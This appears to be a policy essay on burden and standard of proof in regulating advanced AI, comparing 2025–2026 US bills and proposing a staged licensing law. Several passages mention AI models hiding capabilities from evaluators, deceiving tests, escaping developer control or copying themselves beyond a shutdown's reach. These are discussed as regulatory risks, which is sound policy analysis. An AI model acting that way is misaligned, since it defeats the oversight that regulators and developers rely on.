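The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose society should stop any AI system with more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but people can show only that a planned system's risk is between 1% and 50%. Under the rule "banned until shown safe", the developer can't show that the risk is below 10%, so the system stays banned. Under "allowed until shown dangerous", the government can't show that the risk is above 10%, so the developer can go ahead. If everyone knew that the risk was 3%, both rules would permit the system.

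The standard of proof, or how strong the evidence has to be, also matters. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Civil courts usually require only that a claim is more likely to be true than not. Even the civil standard could be far too demanding for a government trying to stop a dangerous AI system, because if it had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it could never stop a system with a 40% risk of causing one. A law should therefore make clear whether the government must prove that a catastrophe will happen or only that the risk of one is too high.

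American regulators faced a demanding standard when they tried to ban asbestos. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years on the evidence and banned most uses in 1989. Two years later a federal court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024.

Lawyers also distinguish a duty to produce evidence from a duty to persuade. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. These laws require companies to disclose information, but not to convince an official that a model is safe before releasing it.

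It makes sense to ask for evidence from whoever can get it most easily, which for AI is the developer. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of one current bill, thinks companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The main argument against this is that nobody can prove that a system is completely safe, so an official who disliked a company could reject whatever evidence it offered.

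### Acting too early or too late

Collingridge's dilemma is that regulators know too little about a technology early on and can change too little later. This is partly a problem of proof, because hardly anyone can meet a high standard at the early stage, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. In his 1980 book, Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts and advised choosing policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily.

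The International AI Safety Report (second edition, February 2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar problem that it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Irving worries about an extreme form of this dilemma, in which the evidence about superintelligence arrives too late.

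Legislatures are also slow, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. This is a reason to start early, but a badly designed early law can be as hard to change as an established industry. Anthropic's draft AI bill, which leaked in October 2026, had this problem. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the bill would have overridden state laws on the most advanced AI without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for a safe model. If the law had turned out to be too weak, only Congress could have strengthened it.

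### What the current proposals require

The table compares the main proposals of 2025 and 2026. The Sanders-Casar bill has two rows because it treats superintelligence differently from other advanced AI.

| Proposal | Default | Who must prove | Standard of proof | How the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibited | In effect, those who want to build it | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | When both conditions hold |
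| Sanders-Casar bill: superintelligence | Prohibited | Nobody, because no proof would be enough | None | Only if Congress changes the law |
| Sanders-Casar bill: other advanced AI | Paused, then released only with approval | Developers, once the pause is over | Rules that a new agency would write | The pause ends when the agency has rules and a review process |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Developers | Approval based on outside evaluation | One model at a time, with each approval |
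| SAFE AI Act | Release allowed if the model meets government standards | Developers, though officials can also block a model | Government standards; for a block, unacceptable danger | When the model meets the standards and no block applies |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Allowed | Government | That the model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | No general restriction to end |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Allowed, with tests and speed limits | Developers assess the risks; government can block risky training | Not yet specified | After a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next |
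| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Allowed | Government, in court | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or very costly damage | No general restriction to end |

None of these proposals is law. The MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, Hashim and colleagues report. MONITOR would require a licence for each model release, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined Representative Lori Trahan's revision.

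Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill in September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Milder bills have also moved slowly. Eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

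Amodei's plan is an outline for legislation, and Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has also promised to revise its leaked draft.

### Prohibition, a temporary pause or pacing

Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The next warning might come too late, which is a good reason to act before there is proof of danger, but it doesn't show that the prohibition should be permanent. Even some supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill seem to have a shorter period in mind. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill,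 as saying that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, supports a temporary pause but opposes the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence. These positions are consistent, because someone who distrusts present methods but thinks researchers may find better ones would want a restriction that could end in response to new evidence. Under the bill, the ban would remain until a new law lifted it, whatever the evidence.

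Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He wants to slow development enough to manage it safely, with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some safety experts think it would still allow dangerous progress.

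Whether a wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on how dangerous the system is and how quickly researchers learn. In the most hopeful part of Bostrom's schedule, just after developers finish a system, the risk falls by 70% a year. A 60-day wait would then remove about 18% of the risk, and a 90-day wait about 26%. The longer wait would lower a 5% risk to under 4%, but it would lower a 50% risk only to 37%, and a 37% risk is far too high on almost any view that counts future generations. Amodei thinks careful development can make the risk very small, so a short wait seems more reasonable to him than to his critics.

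Sacks objects that the plan is regulatory capture. This is a reasonable worry about any rule with a large fixed cost. If preparing the evidence costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. Exempting small training runs would remove most of the disadvantage to smaller companies, though a growing company would face the full cost as soon as its runs passed the limit.

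Hashim suspects Anthropic of a different kind of self-interest. He thinks the leaked draft was designed to protect the company from the government. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about officials enforcing rules against it than about whether they can enforce rules against everyone. If Sacks is right, lawmakers should remove requirements that keep out small competitors, and if Hashim is right, they should give regulators more power. They could do both by applying strict rules only to the largest developers.

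### Set the trigger early enough

A trigger determines which systems a rule covers. One option is the amount of computing power used in training, as in the draft treaty. Inspectors can check this amount before a developer starts training, but the limit becomes outdated as training methods improve.

Another option is to base the trigger on what a system can do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. A capability trigger is closer to the danger, but developers can usually measure an ability only after training the system. Some systems might also hide what they can do.

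Testing takes time, so even an accurate test can give its answer too late. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every four months and testing takes three months. By the time the results arrive, the newest system will be

2^(3/4) = 1.7

times as capable as the one that evaluators tested. To stop development before it reaches a dangerous level, the regulator would have to set the trigger at about 60% of that level. If AI took over most AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, the trigger would have to be at one eighth of it.

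A regulator can't choose this margin without knowing how fast AI is improving. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A sensible rule would combine the two triggers, requiring developers to notify the regulator when they pass a low computing limit and to stop when they reach a capability limit.

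Some triggers for government action are designed to apply only when harm is near. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes one in Anthropic's draft. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A danger six months away might not count as imminent, and by the time it did, it might be too late to act. Hashim still credits the draft with useful provisions on escaped models and automated AI research.

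*Congress moves at tech pace* makes a related complaint about the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have had 72 hours to report serious incidents, including many that had done no harm, but officials could have acted only on large incidents.

### Ask for evidence that can exist

A strict standard can turn a temporary restriction into a permanent one. Suppose a law lifts a ban once tests show, with 95% confidence, that a system has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year of use. If each trial reproduces a year of use and the trials are independent, developers need *n* trials without a catastrophe, where

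0.999^*n* = 0.05.

Showing by testing that a system is safe would take about 3,000 trials. Nobody could run thousands of realistic trials of superintelligence, since the first failure might kill everyone. Developers would need other kinds of evidence, such as an understanding of how the system reaches its decisions.

The conditions in the 2025 statement are less exact. It doesn't specify how many scientists would make a consensus or who would count them, and measured public support depends on how pollsters word the question. A law based on the statement would have to define how to establish scientific consensus and measure public support, or the two sides could disagree about whether the conditions had been met.

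### Choose the judge

Even a good standard fails if a developer can choose who applies it. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, and the developer can keep trying different auditors. With five auditors making independent mistakes, the chance that at least one passes the model is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

If the regulator assigned a single auditor, the chance would stay at 20%.

Under Anthropic's draft, auditors could certify themselves. Companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an auditor who wanted more work would still have a reason to be lenient. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". MONITOR and FRONTIER also rely on independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Government evaluators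 don't need to please a customer, but they may need the approval of a president who wants a model released or blocked.

Courts could protect companies from officials who abuse their power. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would have decided "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have had to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, objected that the court was not also required to consider the harm from *not* blocking the model.

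Requiring a court's approval to stop a model is a reasonable safeguard, but it is slow. A law could let officials stop a model immediately for a short period and require a court's approval only to extend the order. A mistaken order would delay a company by a few weeks, while an escaped model could do irreversible harm.

### Decide who has to win the next vote

An expiry date on a moratorium shifts the burden of passing a law from its opponents to its supporters. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Supporters could then keep the halt in place by blocking any new law, whereas if it expired after two years, they would have to win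 a vote to keep it.

Expiry dates can also weaken a restriction. A developer who expects a pause to end automatically can buy chips and wait, without producing any evidence of safety. One remedy is to have a licensing system take effect when the pause ends, instead of allowing unrestricted development.

The starting date also matters. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a company's AI improves, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Irving is right that superintelligence is two to three years away, most of these rules would apply for only the last 6 to 18 months before it arrives, even if Congress passed the bill today.

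### Keep the power to withdraw permission

Permission is easier to grant if a regulator can take it back. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

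A shutdown power is useless once a system has copied itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, or once people have downloaded it. It may also become politically unusable if hospitals and banks rely on the model, because switching it off would do immediate harm, while the danger this prevents may still be uncertain. This is Collingridge's dilemma again. Regulators can reduce it by limiting the number of users at first and requiring important services to have a backup.

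### From a pause to a licence

For advanced AI short of superintelligence, the Sanders-Casar bill would begin with a pause and later require approval for each release. But the pause would end once the new agency had rules and a review process, even if no one had shown that the reviews could detect danger. The hypothetical law below requires that evidence first, and applies to models much more capable than today's best.

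| Stage | What developers may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, for up to two years | Use and study existing models | Evaluators find all 59 faults that a separate team has hidden in practice models |
| Licence to train | Train one model in a secure data centre | The developer shows that outsiders can't steal the model and that staff can shut it down |
| Testing | Let evaluators and a few staff use the model, but not to build its successor | Evaluators chosen by the regulator find no dangerous fault in at least 90 days |
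| Limited release | Serve a limited number of customers, with no downloads | The developer reports every serious incident for six months and shows that it has fixed the causes |
| General release | Sell access widely, under a two-year licence | The developer shows that the model is still safe enough to renew the licence |

The number 59 comes from the same kind of calculation as the 3,000 trials. Evaluators who detect only 95% of faults would find all 59 less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. So if evaluators find all 59, we can be fairly confident that they detect at least 95% of faults like these. This test is feasible, unlike a trial of superintelligence, because the practice models can be weak enough to be harmless.

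The regulator could suspend a licence for 30 days on reasonable suspicion, which would keep the burden of proof light in an emergency. To extend the suspension, it would have to persuade a court that the risk was probably above 10%.

How much safety the tests provide depends on how risky models are before testing. The next table shows the chance that a model is unsafe despite passing, if the tests also wrongly reject 20% of safe models.

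| Chance that the model is unsafe before testing | Tests detect 95% of unsafe models | Tests detect 50% of unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 50% | 6% | 38% |

If the tests work as well on real models as on practice ones, the estimated chance that a model is unsafe falls below the 10% limit in both rows once it passes. But the faults hidden in practice models may be easier to find than those of a system trying to deceive its evaluators. If the tests detect only half of unsafe models, someone who initially put the chance at 50% should still refuse the licence to a model that passes. The limit for each model should also be well below 10%, because small risks add up over a series of models.

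Evaluators might still be missing half of the hidden faults when the two years are up. Under this law, Congress would then have to vote on renewing the pause. Without a renewal, licensing would begin with the tests available. Licensing a single model on those tests would be reasonable for a legislator who put the initial risk at 10%, but not for one who put it at 50%. Both legislators would know from the failed trials how poor the tests were, but they would still have to judge how likely the models were to be unsafe.
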